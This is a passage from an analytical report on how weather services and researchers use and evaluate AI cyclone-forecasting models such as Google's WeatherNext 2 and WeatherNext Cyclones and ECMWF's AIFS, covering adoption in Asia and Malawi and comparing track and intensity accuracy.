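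ECMWF's AI ensemble is another alternative for forecasting track, but not yet for intensity. Local 10 called the intensity forecasts from ECMWF's AI model "absolutely atrocious" in 2025. ECMWF introduced a correction for the single forecast in August 2026, but not for the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer. Cangialosi's slides nonetheless list ECMWF's AI among the models that are good for intensity, which overrates the uncorrected version.

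Google's and ECMWF's AI models are also not fully independent of each other. Norcross told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026) that most other AI models start from the European analysis of current conditions, as Google's does. If that analysis misplaces a feature that steers a storm, several AI models may forecast the same wrong track.

### Broadcasters and the released weights

During Lowell, Norcross introduced a map on FOX Weather that showed where damaging winds had "a reasonable chance of occurring". The map used data from WeatherNext 3, which Google had released that week. The usual forecast cone shows only where the storm's centre is likely to go, so a map of possible wind gusts can be more useful to people who live outside the cone. Norcross told viewers that FOX was "still evaluating this new tool" and that the map relied on Google's forecast alone.

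This wasn't a use of the open release either. FOX took data from Google, with Google's permission, and WeatherNext 3's weights aren't public.

A search up to early December 2026 found no record of a US agency running the released weights of WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones. The search covered NHC and its parent agency, NOAA. NOAA's AI systems build on the older GraphCast, and its public accounts of the cyclone model describe forecasts that Google supplies. NHC has little need to run the model for everyday forecasting, since it already receives those forecasts and Brennan's team regularly gives Google feedback on them. A local copy would be more useful as a backup if Google's service failed during a storm.

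## Use by weather services in other countries

Outside the waters that NHC covers, the best-documented user of Google's cyclone forecasts is Weathernews, a private Japanese forecasting company that has measured their accuracy on typhoons since 2025. Several Asian weather services run GraphCast, Google's older weather model, on their own computers, so they have most of the skills they would need to run WeatherNext 2. Their most detailed public account of this work dates from 2025, before Google released WeatherNext 2.

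Searches found no documented use of Google's cyclone model by the Philippine weather service, PAGASA, or the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center (JTWC) since August 2026. The searches did not cover other services by name. It is unclear whether those of Taiwan, India, Bangladesh, Australia, the Pacific islands, Réunion, Madagascar, Mozambique, Mexico or the Caribbean have adopted the model, or how well it performed in the north Indian Ocean in 2026. The southern hemisphere's cyclone season, which runs roughly from November to April, had barely begun by early December.

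### Partnerships and presentations

Google wrote in *Google's AI models are helping forecast extreme weather in the Philippines* (Manila Bulletin, 2025) that PAGASA and Weathernews were receiving its cyclone model as part of their forecasting toolkit. A Google vice president was encouraged to see the company's models "being used in The Philippines". It is unclear from these statements who at PAGASA saw the forecasts and whether the forecasts influenced a warning.

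PAGASA's own account is more specific. It is in the Typhoon Committee's *Activity Report 2025*, written by a team of experts from weather services in East and Southeast Asia. PAGASA describes several AI models that it runs, tests or receives, but doesn't mention Google's cyclone model. On this evidence, the Philippine case reaches at most the first stage, "consulted", and it predates the open release by eight months.

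The evidence for the UK and Jamaica is weaker still. The Met Office collaborates with Google DeepMind, but its forecasters may not use the model. Hunt attributes Jamaica's extra day of warning before Hurricane Melissa to an NHC forecast, so the island's own service didn't need access to the model.

Lack of awareness probably isn't keeping Asian weather services from using WeatherNext. In April 2026, experts from 11 countries and territories, including Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam, attended a workshop in Shanghai that featured DeepMind's work, ECMWF's AIFS and several Chinese models, according to the Typhoon Committee's *Workshop on AI Applications in Tropical Cyclone Analysis and Prediction* (2026).

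### Weathernews and Typhoon Jangmi

Weathernews found that Google's model had 40% smaller track errors and 20% smaller intensity errors than "conventional benchmarks" in the 2025 typhoon season, according to its *Executive Summary of the Weather & Climate Forecast Conference (WCFC) 2025* (2025). The summary doesn't name the benchmarks, so these percentages are hard to compare with NHC's.

The firm's test on Typhoon Jangmi is clearer. Jangmi formed near the Caroline Islands on 27 May 2026, struck Okinawa on 1 June and came ashore in Wakayama, on Japan's main island, late on 2 June (UTC). *Typhoon No. 6 (JANGMI) in 2026* (Weathernews, 2026) compares the average tracks of nine ensembles, three of them AI-based (Google's, ECMWF's and NOAA's) and six physics-based. Google's had the smallest position errors, below about 200 kilometres even five days ahead.

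All nine tracks were ensemble averages, so averaging gave Google's model no advantage over the others. But this was one storm, and many of the other models also predicted the right general route before Jangmi formed, even though typhoons rarely take that route in June. Weathernews also works with Google, so its comparison isn't independent.

This case belongs at the second stage, tested. It used forecasts that Google computed before the open release.

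Despite these results, Weathernews said in December 2025 that it had based its official typhoon tracks on ECMWF's AIFS since August. It said these tracks were about 20% more accurate than forecasts from JTWC and the Japan Meteorological Agency. One reason for choosing AIFS may be that Google's June 2025 terms for live data excluded residents of Japan, though a partner could have had a separate agreement.

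### What Asian services run instead

Seven services described their AI models in the Typhoon Committee's report. Five of them run GraphCast, and none mentions WeatherNext Cyclones or Weather Lab. The table applies the five stages to the models they use.

| Service | AI models in 2025 | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| China | GraphCast, FengQing, Pangu-Weather, FengWu, FuXi, FourCastNet; receives AIFS | Run locally, displayed to forecasters |
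| Hong Kong | GraphCast, Aurora, FengQing, FengWu, FuXi, Pangu-Weather | Run locally, several weighed in official track forecasts |
| Japan | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, AIFS | Run locally and tested on past storms |
| South Korea | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet | Run locally, displayed to forecasters |
| Philippines | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather; receives tracks from other services | Run locally, other services' tracks displayed to forecasters |
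| Macao | AIFS; Pangu-Weather on trial | AIFS displayed to forecasters |
| Malaysia | Receives tracks from other services | Consulted |

GraphCast is now called WeatherNext Graph, so a true statement that one of these services runs a WeatherNext model could refer to this older model, which has no cyclone maps.

South Korea has used GraphCast operationally since February 2024, a few months after Google published the model. In 2025 it was also adding GenCast, Google's first ensemble model. A well-equipped weather service can evidently adopt an open model quickly, so South Korea is a likely candidate for early use of WeatherNext 2.

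Hong Kong has gone furthest in relying on AI for official forecasts. After its observatory introduced AI guidance in 2025, errors in its cyclone track forecasts fell by more than 30% at four and five days ahead, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Using Probabilities to Improve Tropical Cyclone Preparedness* (2026). This compares forecasts from before and after the change, so some of the improvement could be due to the later storms being easier to forecast.

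China has strong models of its own, so it has less reason than most countries to adopt a foreign one. Five days after Google's release, The News International's *Typhoon Dolphin* (2026) reported that AI models were being used alongside physics-based ones as Dolphin approached China. The article, which draws on *China Daily*, names FengWu, Pangu-Weather and FuXi as the country's leading models but gives no scores for their forecasts of the storm.

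The Typhoon Committee's experts scored 19 AI forecasts on the typhoons of 2024. The average track error was 64 kilometres at one day, 159 at three and 417 at five. In a comparison with the official forecasts of five agencies, the AI models had smaller track errors, and the gap widened with lead time. But the experts picked each service's best-scoring AI model for this comparison after seeing the results, and South Korea alone had nine to choose from. Choosing them this way makes the AI group look somewhat better than a forecaster could have expected in advance.

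### Why the starting analysis matters

South Korea's nine forecasts come from running three AI models from each of three analyses: ECMWF's, one from Korea's own global model (KIM), and one from the Unified Model, which the UK Met Office developed. The results show how much accuracy depends on the starting data, which is useful for anyone planning to run WeatherNext 2. The table gives average track errors in kilometres for the 2024 season.

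| AI model | Starting analysis | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | ECMWF | 52 | 134 | 340 |
| GraphCast | KIM | 74 | 161 | 500 |
| GraphCast | Unified Model | 71 | 173 | 391 |
| Pangu-Weather | ECMWF | 54 | 135 | 318 |
| Pangu-Weather | KIM | 77 | 194 | 569 |
| Pangu-Weather | Unified Model | 72 | 188 | 460 |

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had almost the same three-day error when the service started them from ECMWF's analysis. Starting GraphCast from one of the other analyses raised its three-day error by 21–29%. The five-day figures are less reliable because large errors for one storm, Typhoon Shanshan, strongly influenced them.

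ECMWF's analysis may be more accurate, but both AI models were also trained on ECMWF data and may perform less well with other data. WeatherNext 2 was trained on ECMWF data too. A service could start the model from its own analysis to avoid depending on ECMWF, but the forecasts would probably be somewhat less accurate.

Two weather services can get different results from the same model and the same source of starting data. Hong Kong and South Korea both ran Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's analysis with the same tracking program, but the average four-day error was 162 kilometres for Hong Kong and 208 kilometres for South Korea. The Typhoon Committee's experts suspect that differences in how each service prepared the data and set up the software caused the gap. Hong Kong also ran the model four times a day and South Korea twice, so the two averages may not cover the same forecasts.

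Researchers at Japan's weather agency found that averaging three AI models with four physics-based ones gave more accurate typhoon track forecasts over 2021–24 than averaging the AI models alone. This supports keeping physics-based models in the average, but the researchers started the AI models from the Japanese analysis, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

### Ways around weak winds

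Every AI model that the Typhoon Committee's experts scored for intensity in 2024 underestimated the strength of typhoons, on average by 23 knots one day ahead and 29 knots three days ahead. WeatherNext Cyclones largely avoids this problem, which is the main reason these services might want it. In the meantime, they have tried several other ways to correct it.

Hong Kong feeds the large-scale weather from an AI model, including the winds that steer a typhoon, into a regional physics-based model. The regional model has a fine grid and simulates the typhoon's core. In a case study, this combination captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024 well. Japanese researchers instead built an AI model with a finer grid around Japan, and it reproduced very strong typhoons.

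China's National Meteorological Center trained a neural network to correct the intensity forecasts of global AI models, and the corrections cut the average error by 40%. The center also has a model that uses satellite images to predict whether a typhoon will intensify rapidly in the next 12 hours, with an accuracy above 75%. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often rapid intensification occurs. If it occurs in only a tenth of cases, a model that never predicts it is right 90% of the time.

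Another Chinese model for predicting rapid intensification went into use just before Jangmi. Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons* that the Hong Kong Observatory and the National Meteorological Center had installed it by late May. Li Qinglan, who leads the project at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, said the model gave real-time updates on the storm.

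ECMWF published its own system, AIFS-TC, on 3 August 2026, three days before Google's release. Maier-Gerber and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a second model to predict its errors. If AIFS forecasts a wind of 60 knots and the second model estimates this is 25 knots too low, the corrected forecast is 85 knots.

The second system consists of a set of decision trees and a neural network. The trees use summary figures, such as the storm's forecast track and strength, while the network uses the forecast wind, temperature, humidity and pressure patterns around the storm. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained both on storms from 2016 to 2024, gave extra weight to rapid intensification, and kept 2025 for testing.

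On the 2025 storms, the correction cut AIFS's average intensity error by about two-thirds, to roughly 11 knots, which was not statistically different from the error of Google's model. AIFS's forecasts had been almost 29 knots too weak on average, and the correction reduced that to about 2 knots. Most of the original error was therefore a consistent underestimate, which is the easiest kind to correct.

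For rapidly intensifying storms, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23, but 23 knots can still separate a Category 2 hurricane from a Category 4.

As of August, the correction was a prototype that ECMWF had not put into real-time use. It was trained on the single AIFS forecast, although Maier-Gerber and colleagues also show it applied to the AIFS ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026. The correction doesn't directly use satellite images or measurements of ocean heat, and it still underestimates the peak of some storms that strengthen quickly.

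ECMWF plans to evaluate the correction with forecasters, for example at Météo-France, whose office on Réunion is the official regional cyclone centre for the south-west Indian Ocean. If the 2025 results hold up in live use, a service that already receives AIFS will have less reason to run Google's model for intensity forecasts. Google's ensemble would still provide an estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are, which a single corrected forecast can't.

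### Malawi's local forecasts

Malawi's weather service, the Department of Climate Change and Meteorological Services, has taken a different route and is testing Forecast-in-a-Box, an ECMWF software package that runs trained AI models on a machine similar to a desktop computer. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) reports that the service can now run a version of Bris, an AI model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (MET Norway). Bris builds on AIFS, and its developers used local expertise to tune this version for Africa.

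The pilot builds on years of training. MET Norway and the Malawian service have worked together since 2019, and in that time Malawi's meteorologists have learned to use weather analysis systems and developed a weather app with Norwegian data. A service that only downloads the WeatherNext 2 weights does not get this support.

Slides published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, list a version of Bris adapted to local geography among the project's expected outcomes. Google's licence lets anyone adapt WeatherNext 2 in a similar way, but a weather service would need staff who can retrain a model, as well as local observations to check the result.

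Lucy Mtilatila, the director of Malawi's weather service, values the control that the project gives it. Because the service takes part in the entire process, she said, "the capacity and knowledge remain with us". The service can choose when to run a forecast and what to produce from it, but it still needs starting data from outside, because even Forecast-in-a-Box relies on supercomputers elsewhere to produce the analysis.

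The project is still a pilot. ECMWF first deployed the package in Malawi in 2025 and completely redesigned it in 2026. Lene Østvand, who manages MET Norway's side of the project, called the model "good enough for this pilot" and expects to adjust it. The pilot is meant to address tropical cyclones, droughts and floods, but Remete gives no scores for any of them.

All the models supplied with Forecast-in-a-Box were built with Anemoi, an open-source framework from ECMWF and its member states. WeatherNext 2 was not built with Anemoi and is not supplied, but users can add other models by writing plugins. A plugin for WeatherNext 2 would make the model easier for small services to run, if their machines had enough memory.

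### What holds smaller services back

Weather services themselves emphasise staff and computing as obstacles. At the Weathernews conference in December 2025, officials from the weather services of Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam discussed what they would need to use AI. The conference summary lists substantial investment in graphics chips for computing, training in AI engineering, and help from large technology companies. Weathernews sells forecasts and has an interest in such partnerships, but the services probably do need the training.

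Staffing is probably the bigger problem for WeatherNext 2, because someone has to keep the model running at night during a typhoon, notice when its input changes, and fix the model when it fails.

A slow internet connection could also use up most of the time that a service could save by running the model locally instead of waiting for Google's gridded data. At one megabit per second, downloading a new analysis of roughly 350 megabytes would take about 47 minutes. Storm-track files are far smaller, so a service with a poor connection would do better to download those.

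The Typhoon Committee has a website where weather services exchange AI storm tracks, but PAGASA's forecasters found that the tracks appeared 6–18 hours after their own first official forecast. The website starts tracking a system only when Japan's weather agency names it as a tropical storm, whereas PAGASA has to start when a low-pressure area inside its zone of responsibility might become one.

Running WeatherNext Cyclones locally would remove the wait for the website but wouldn't fully solve this problem, because Google's tracker also needs a starting position for the storm. The Typhoon Committee planned to test other AI models on these early stages in 2026, with Malaysia leading the work on weak systems and Hong Kong and Vietnam on storm formation. Vietnam's delegation has asked for more sharing of observations and real-time forecasts, according to VOV's *AI use in typhoon forecasting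 discussed at ESCAP/WMO Typhoon Committee meeting*.

Under the Typhoon Committee's policy, services exchange the tracks for research and "not for operational tropical cyclone forecasting". Yet PAGASA reports that it has partly integrated them into its forecasters' main display as a reference for operations. The policy is due for review in 2026. It would not cover forecasts that a service computes from the WeatherNext 2 weights, whose licence permits operational use.

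The Typhoon Committee's experts report "some resistance" to using AI in operations, and name explainability and performance among the main reasons. They recommend studying individual storms that AI models forecast well or badly. Typhoon Danas, in July 2025, is a good example because AI models forecast part of its track well and part of it badly. Five days before the storm was named, they correctly predicted that it would enter the South China Sea, while physics-based models predicted that it would cross the open Pacific. But the AI tracks then continued to the wrong part of the Chinese coast. By the next day, most of them showed the storm's sharp turn towards Taiwan, at least a day before the physics-based models came close to the actual track.

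Forecasters who trust the model may still be unable to use everything it offers. WMO surveyed 78 countries and found that only 43% of respondents used probability forecasts in operations. Of those, 56% had trained users to interpret them. If each country counts once, that is about 19 of the 78. For the rest, most of the benefit of a 1,000-member ensemble would be wasted. WMO warns that such ensembles can produce more uncertainty than a forecaster can easily process, and that rapid progress could leave smaller services further behind.

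PAGASA pairs its storm-surge probabilities with tables of likely impacts. The tables help local governments see which areas may flood and when, so officials don't have to interpret an ensemble themselves.

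## Research that runs, tests or builds on the released model

Researchers outside Google have published very little work with the released weights. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026, four months after the release, found two outside papers that use forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones or its near twin, WeatherNext 2. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compares ensemble models and takes its WeatherNext forecasts from Google's archive. The paper on TC-Next, a cyclone-tracking network, doesn't state that its forecasts came from running the weights, but they probably did. Kashif's software conversion is the only clearly documented case of someone outside Google running the weights.

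Two November papers on cyclone forecasting don't use the model in their methods or results. Of the other three works, one runs the weights, one probably does, and one scores forecasts that Google computed. None of the five works relies only on published scores.

Three of the four papers do use GraphCast or GenCast, Google's older open models, which were public long before August 2026.

### How TC-Next works

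TC-Next is a neural network that turns another model's weather forecast into a forecast of a cyclone's track and intensity up to 24 hours ahead. Wang and colleagues trained it on 801 storms in and around the western Pacific from 1990 to 2017. It has 3.6 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as one of WeatherNext's four networks. Training takes about an hour on Google's chips.

The network first takes in five snapshots of the storm, six hours apart, covering the past 24 hours. Each combines the weather over the region, an infrared satellite image centred on the storm, and the storm's recorded position and wind speed. The network then condenses this history into a memory.

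The network then steps through the global model's forecast for the next 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. At each step it uses the weather in a window around the storm's last predicted position to predict how far the storm will move and how much its wind will change. If a storm has winds of 80 knots and the network predicts changes of +5, +5, 0 and −5 knots over the four steps, the 24-hour forecast is 85 knots. Satellite images exist only for the past, so they influence the forecast only through the memory.

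TC-Next requires only standard variables from the global model, such as pressure, wind and humidity. Wang and colleagues could therefore train it on GraphCast's forecasts and apply it to WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts without retraining. TC-Next does not use Google's cyclone maps; only the competing forecast, from Google's own tracker, does.

### What TC-Next gains

The comparison with Google's tracker covers 29 western Pacific storms from 2025. In the more realistic of two tests, TC-Next started from the storm estimates that warning centres issue in real time. Its average intensity error was 3.9 knots at 6 hours and 7.3 knots at 24 hours, compared with 8.0 and 9.5 knots for Google's tracker. The track errors were nearly equal, with TC-Next's smaller at 6 and 24 hours and less than 0.6 kilometres larger in between.

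Much of TC-Next's early intensity gain probably comes from starting with the storm's observed wind speed, which Google's network never receives. A storm's wind usually changes little in six hours, so even a forecast of no change might have done well at that range. Wang and colleagues didn't compare TC-Next with a no-change forecast or with Google's forecast shifted to match the storm's current strength, an adjustment NHC makes. Their result therefore doesn't establish that TC-Next is better at predicting changes in strength.

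The satellite images contribute little. Wang and colleagues trained a second version without them and tested both versions on GraphCast forecasts of storms from 2019 and 2020. At 24 hours, the images reduced the track error by 2.2 kilometres, to about 69, and the intensity error by 0.15 knots. At 6 and 12 hours, the intensity forecasts were very slightly better without them.

TC-Next outperforms TempestExtremes, a conventional tracker that locates storms using a model's pressure and temperature fields, by a much larger margin. Wang and colleagues compared the two on forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model, but not WeatherNext. TC-Next's track errors were 15–49% smaller, and its intensity errors were below 11 knots, while those of TempestExtremes were at least 15 knots. TempestExtremes found the storm in only 54–70% of cases, and the comparison leaves out the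 rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of its intensity error arises because the strongest wind on a coarse grid isn't the same measure as the one-minute wind in the best track.

TC-Next covers one region and only the first 24 hours, whereas Google's lead over other track guidance is most valuable several days ahead. TC-Next also produces a single forecast, and its developers leave an ensemble version to future work. They scored each member of WeatherNext Cyclones separately and averaged the errors. This is a fair way to compare single forecasts, but forecasters normally use the ensemble average, which has a smaller error. The best tracks for 2025 were still provisional.

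### Where the WeatherNext fields came from

Wang and colleagues name the archive that supplied their Pangu-Weather and ECMWF forecasts, but give no source for the WeatherNext Cyclones fields. Several details suggest that they ran the released weights:

- Google's documentation describes gridded archives for WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3. For WeatherNext Cyclones, Weather Lab offers only storm tracks, which TC-Next can't use as input.
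- The team scored four ensemble members, the number a user gets by running each of the four released networks once. Google's live ensemble in 2025 had 50.
- The storm records date from 18 August 2026, twelve days after the release.

The TC-Next team probably ran the model locally, although this is not documented. It needed forecasts from 601 start times, each with four members of four steps, or about 9,600 steps in total. At the speed Google quotes for the full-size model, that would take less than three hours on one TPU. Google gave the team computing time through a programme for researchers, so it might also have supplied the fields directly.

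It is also unclear whether TC-Next read a single member or the average of all four. The team reports 7.9 gibibytes of stored data for the 601 start times, which is the right size for one set of forecast fields per start time, not four. That set could be either a single member or the average. Using the average would have given TC-Next some of the error cancellation that the comparison was meant to exclude.

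### WeatherNext 2 on the storms of 2025

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested WeatherNext 2 on cyclones from every ocean basin. The team is based mainly at the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA, and none of them co-wrote the *Nature* paper. Their benchmark labels the model FGN, the name of its network design. Rasp and colleagues describe the performance of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones as "extremely similar", so the results should apply to both.

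The 2025 test covers 53 storms that reached hurricane strength. The team used only one 15-day forecast per storm, which makes the cases far more independent than the overlapping forecasts in NHC's tables. Each forecast starts at least 12 hours before the storm's first recorded wind speed. WeatherNext 2 went into operation only in October 2025, so Google presumably computed many of these forecasts after the storms had happened.

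Chalumeau and colleagues scored each ensemble's forecast of the storm's position by converting its members' positions into a probability map. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the map gave to the storm's true position, so lower is better. This method avoids averaging the members' positions, which can be misleading when an ensemble splits. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble formed separate clusters, and their average position fell between the clusters.

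| | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that contained the storm | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Average location score | 12.13 | 12.55 | 13.06 |
| Share of storms with the best score | 59% | 34% | 7% |

The location scores cover the 41 storms that appeared in enough members of every ensemble. The gap of 0.93 between WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble means that WeatherNext 2 typically gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times as much probability as ECMWF's ensemble did. It scored better on about 90% of the storms, far more than would be expected by chance. Its lead over GenCast is less certain. WeatherNext 2 scored better on 25 of the 41 storms (61%), but if the two models were equally good, it would still do at least that well about one time in ten.

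The first row of the table gives some evidence on storm formation, which NHC's scores don't cover. The forecasts began so early that a member usually had to develop the storm before the tracker could find it, and more of WeatherNext 2's members did so. But the team included only storms that formed, so this measure doesn't show how often WeatherNext 2 gives false alarms, and a model that predicted too many storms would also do well on it. The tracker may also have missed some storms that members did develop.

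WeatherNext 2 was also best at placing the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure, but its peak winds were too weak, by about as much as GenCast's. This doesn't contradict the good intensity scores from NHC, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the winds from the weather grid, while the model's intensity forecasts come from its cyclone maps. Google's archive doesn't include those maps, although a local run would have produced them, so the researchers didn't test the feature that makes the released model unusual.

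The ensemble was also too narrow several days ahead. The wind around a storm fell outside the range of all 49 members more often than it should have, usually because every member forecast winds that were too weak. Anyone who uses WeatherNext 2's gridded winds to estimate the chance of damage should correct for this.

Chalumeau and colleagues ran GenCast's released weights for an earlier set of storms. Each 15-day ensemble member took about 30 minutes, which limited how many storms they could include. WeatherNext 2 takes less than a minute, so many research groups can now run a similar test with several forecasts per storm.

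### Physical consistency and the coarse grid

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested one aspect of physical coherence, a subject that a referee of the *Nature* paper had raised. In a real cyclone, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The team took each ensemble member's strongest wind and lowest pressure near the storm, then checked whether the members with the strongest winds also had the lowest pressures.

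They compared ranks, so winds that were uniformly too weak wouldn't affect the result. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for ECMWF's analyses, where −1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly. GenCast's training method is designed to capture how variables depend on each other, yet WeatherNext 2 did almost as well without it. This supports the Google team's claim that a model can learn these relationships without being directly rewarded for them.

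The test is fairly weak, though, because a model could pass it with the wrong wind speed at every pressure, as long as the order was right. Another diagnostic in the same paper found a small flaw in WeatherNext 2. Its pressure and wind fields contain more fine-scale variation than ECMWF's analyses, and for pressure the excess grows as the forecast runs.

None of the papers tries to explain why the model forecasts intensity so well on a 28-kilometre grid, but the results from TC-Next offer a clue. TC-Next is a second network that estimates a storm's strength from a finished weather forecast. It learned from far fewer storms than Google's model did and still produced good short-range intensity forecasts, though it had the advantage of being given the current wind speed. The Google team had argued that a network of this kind would have too few storms to learn from.

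It also did about as well with GraphCast's older forecasts as with those of WeatherNext Cyclones. Its average 24-hour intensity error was 7.5 knots with GraphCast in 2019–20 and between 7.3 and 7.8 knots with WeatherNext Cyclones in 2025. The storms were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the finding by Alet and colleagues that joint training on weather and storms barely changed the strength of storms in the weather fields. Any good coarse forecast may contain information about how a storm's strength will change over the next day, and the difficulty may lie in extracting it.

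With the released weights, a researcher could experiment more directly by changing one input, such as the winds high above a storm, and seeing how the cyclone maps respond. The searches found no paper that does this.

### Regional models and the papers that leave WeatherNext out

The searches also found no outside paper that retrains WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext Cyclones on regional data. In *DaYu-TC*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a separate fine-grid model to sharpen global AI forecasts of western Pacific storms. They tested it on forecasts from four global models, including GraphCast, without retraining it for each, so it could in principle be applied to WeatherNext 2 forecasts too.

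DaYu-TC's developers report that it forecasts storm intensity better than several global AI models. All of those models tend to make storms too weak, and none has Google's cyclone maps, so the result doesn't show how DaYu-TC compares with WeatherNext Cyclones. Researchers could now compare the two on DaYu-TC's test storms, which are from 2023, because Google released an edition of its cyclone model whose training data end in 2022.

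In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, Wang, Allen and Ganguly (2026) study ways to improve an ensemble's average track, for example by removing the members whose tracks are furthest from the rest. They used only physics-based ensembles, so the percentages they report don't apply to Google's ensemble. Researchers could test the idea on WeatherNext without the weights, because Weather Lab's archive contains every member's track.

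### Google's rain and satellite datasets

The two datasets Google opened on 13 November 2026 are more useful for forecasting rain than for a cyclone's track or wind. SatWeave combines images from American, European and Japanese weather satellites into a global mosaic with 17 bands of visible and infrared light. PARDIG estimates rain and snowfall worldwide every 15 minutes on a grid of about 10 kilometres.

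Shalev, Rasp and colleagues (2026), in *PARDIG*, built the rain dataset to fill the gaps in radar measurements from space. The radar on the Global Precipitation Measurement satellite is accurate, but it scans a strip only 245 kilometres wide and returns to any one place only every few days. The team trained a network to predict the radar's readings from ECMWF weather data and SatWeave images, which together cover the globe. During training they scored the network only where the radar had taken measurements, and they then applied it worldwide.

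The estimates compare well with ground measurements that the team didn't use in training. For rain of at least 1 millimetre an hour over the United States, PARDIG had a critical success index of 0.48, compared with 0.38 for the best version of NASA's IMERG dataset. At 25 millimetres an hour, PARDIG scored 0.12, while the other datasets scored 0.03 or less. Its advantage was much smaller for Typhoon Shanshan, which struck Japan in 2024 and was the only typhoon among the paper's main case studies. For rain of at least 24 millimetres in six hours, PARDIG scored 0.46 and IMERG 0.43.

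Training on PARDIG also improves forecasts. WeatherNext 3 has one output trained on IMERG and another trained on an early version of PARDIG. Shalev and colleagues found that the PARDIG output's six-hour forecasts had about 15% less error over the United States than the IMERG output's. Someone could train a second network to predict PARDIG rainfall from WeatherNext 2's forecasts, leaving WeatherNext 2's weights unchanged. That could help with landfalling storms, where flooding is often a major danger.

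The datasets are much less useful for retraining the cyclone model itself. They contain no storm positions, wind speeds or wind radii, which Google took from best tracks that were already public. WeatherNext 2 has no input for satellite images, so a researcher would have to add one and train the network to use it. The benefit for cyclones might be small, judging by TC-Next's test without images and WeatherNext 3's modest gains.

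The length of the record is another limit. The main version of PARDIG and the SatWeave images behind it start in 2016, whereas WeatherNext's weather training data go back to 1979. Google DeepMind describes the datasets as "multi-decade", which is true of a historical version of PARDIG that covers 1999–2023. That version relies on older satellite data, and Shalev and colleagues advise caution with the years before 2008.

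PARDIG is also a model's estimate, not a measurement, so a network trained on it will learn some of its errors. PARDIG is less reliable in some high mountains and beyond about 67 degrees north and south, where the radar doesn't reach. It uses ECMWF's short-range forecasts as input, and WeatherNext 2 depends on ECMWF too, so a researcher who scores WeatherNext 2's rainfall against PARDIG should also use rain gauges or ground radar.
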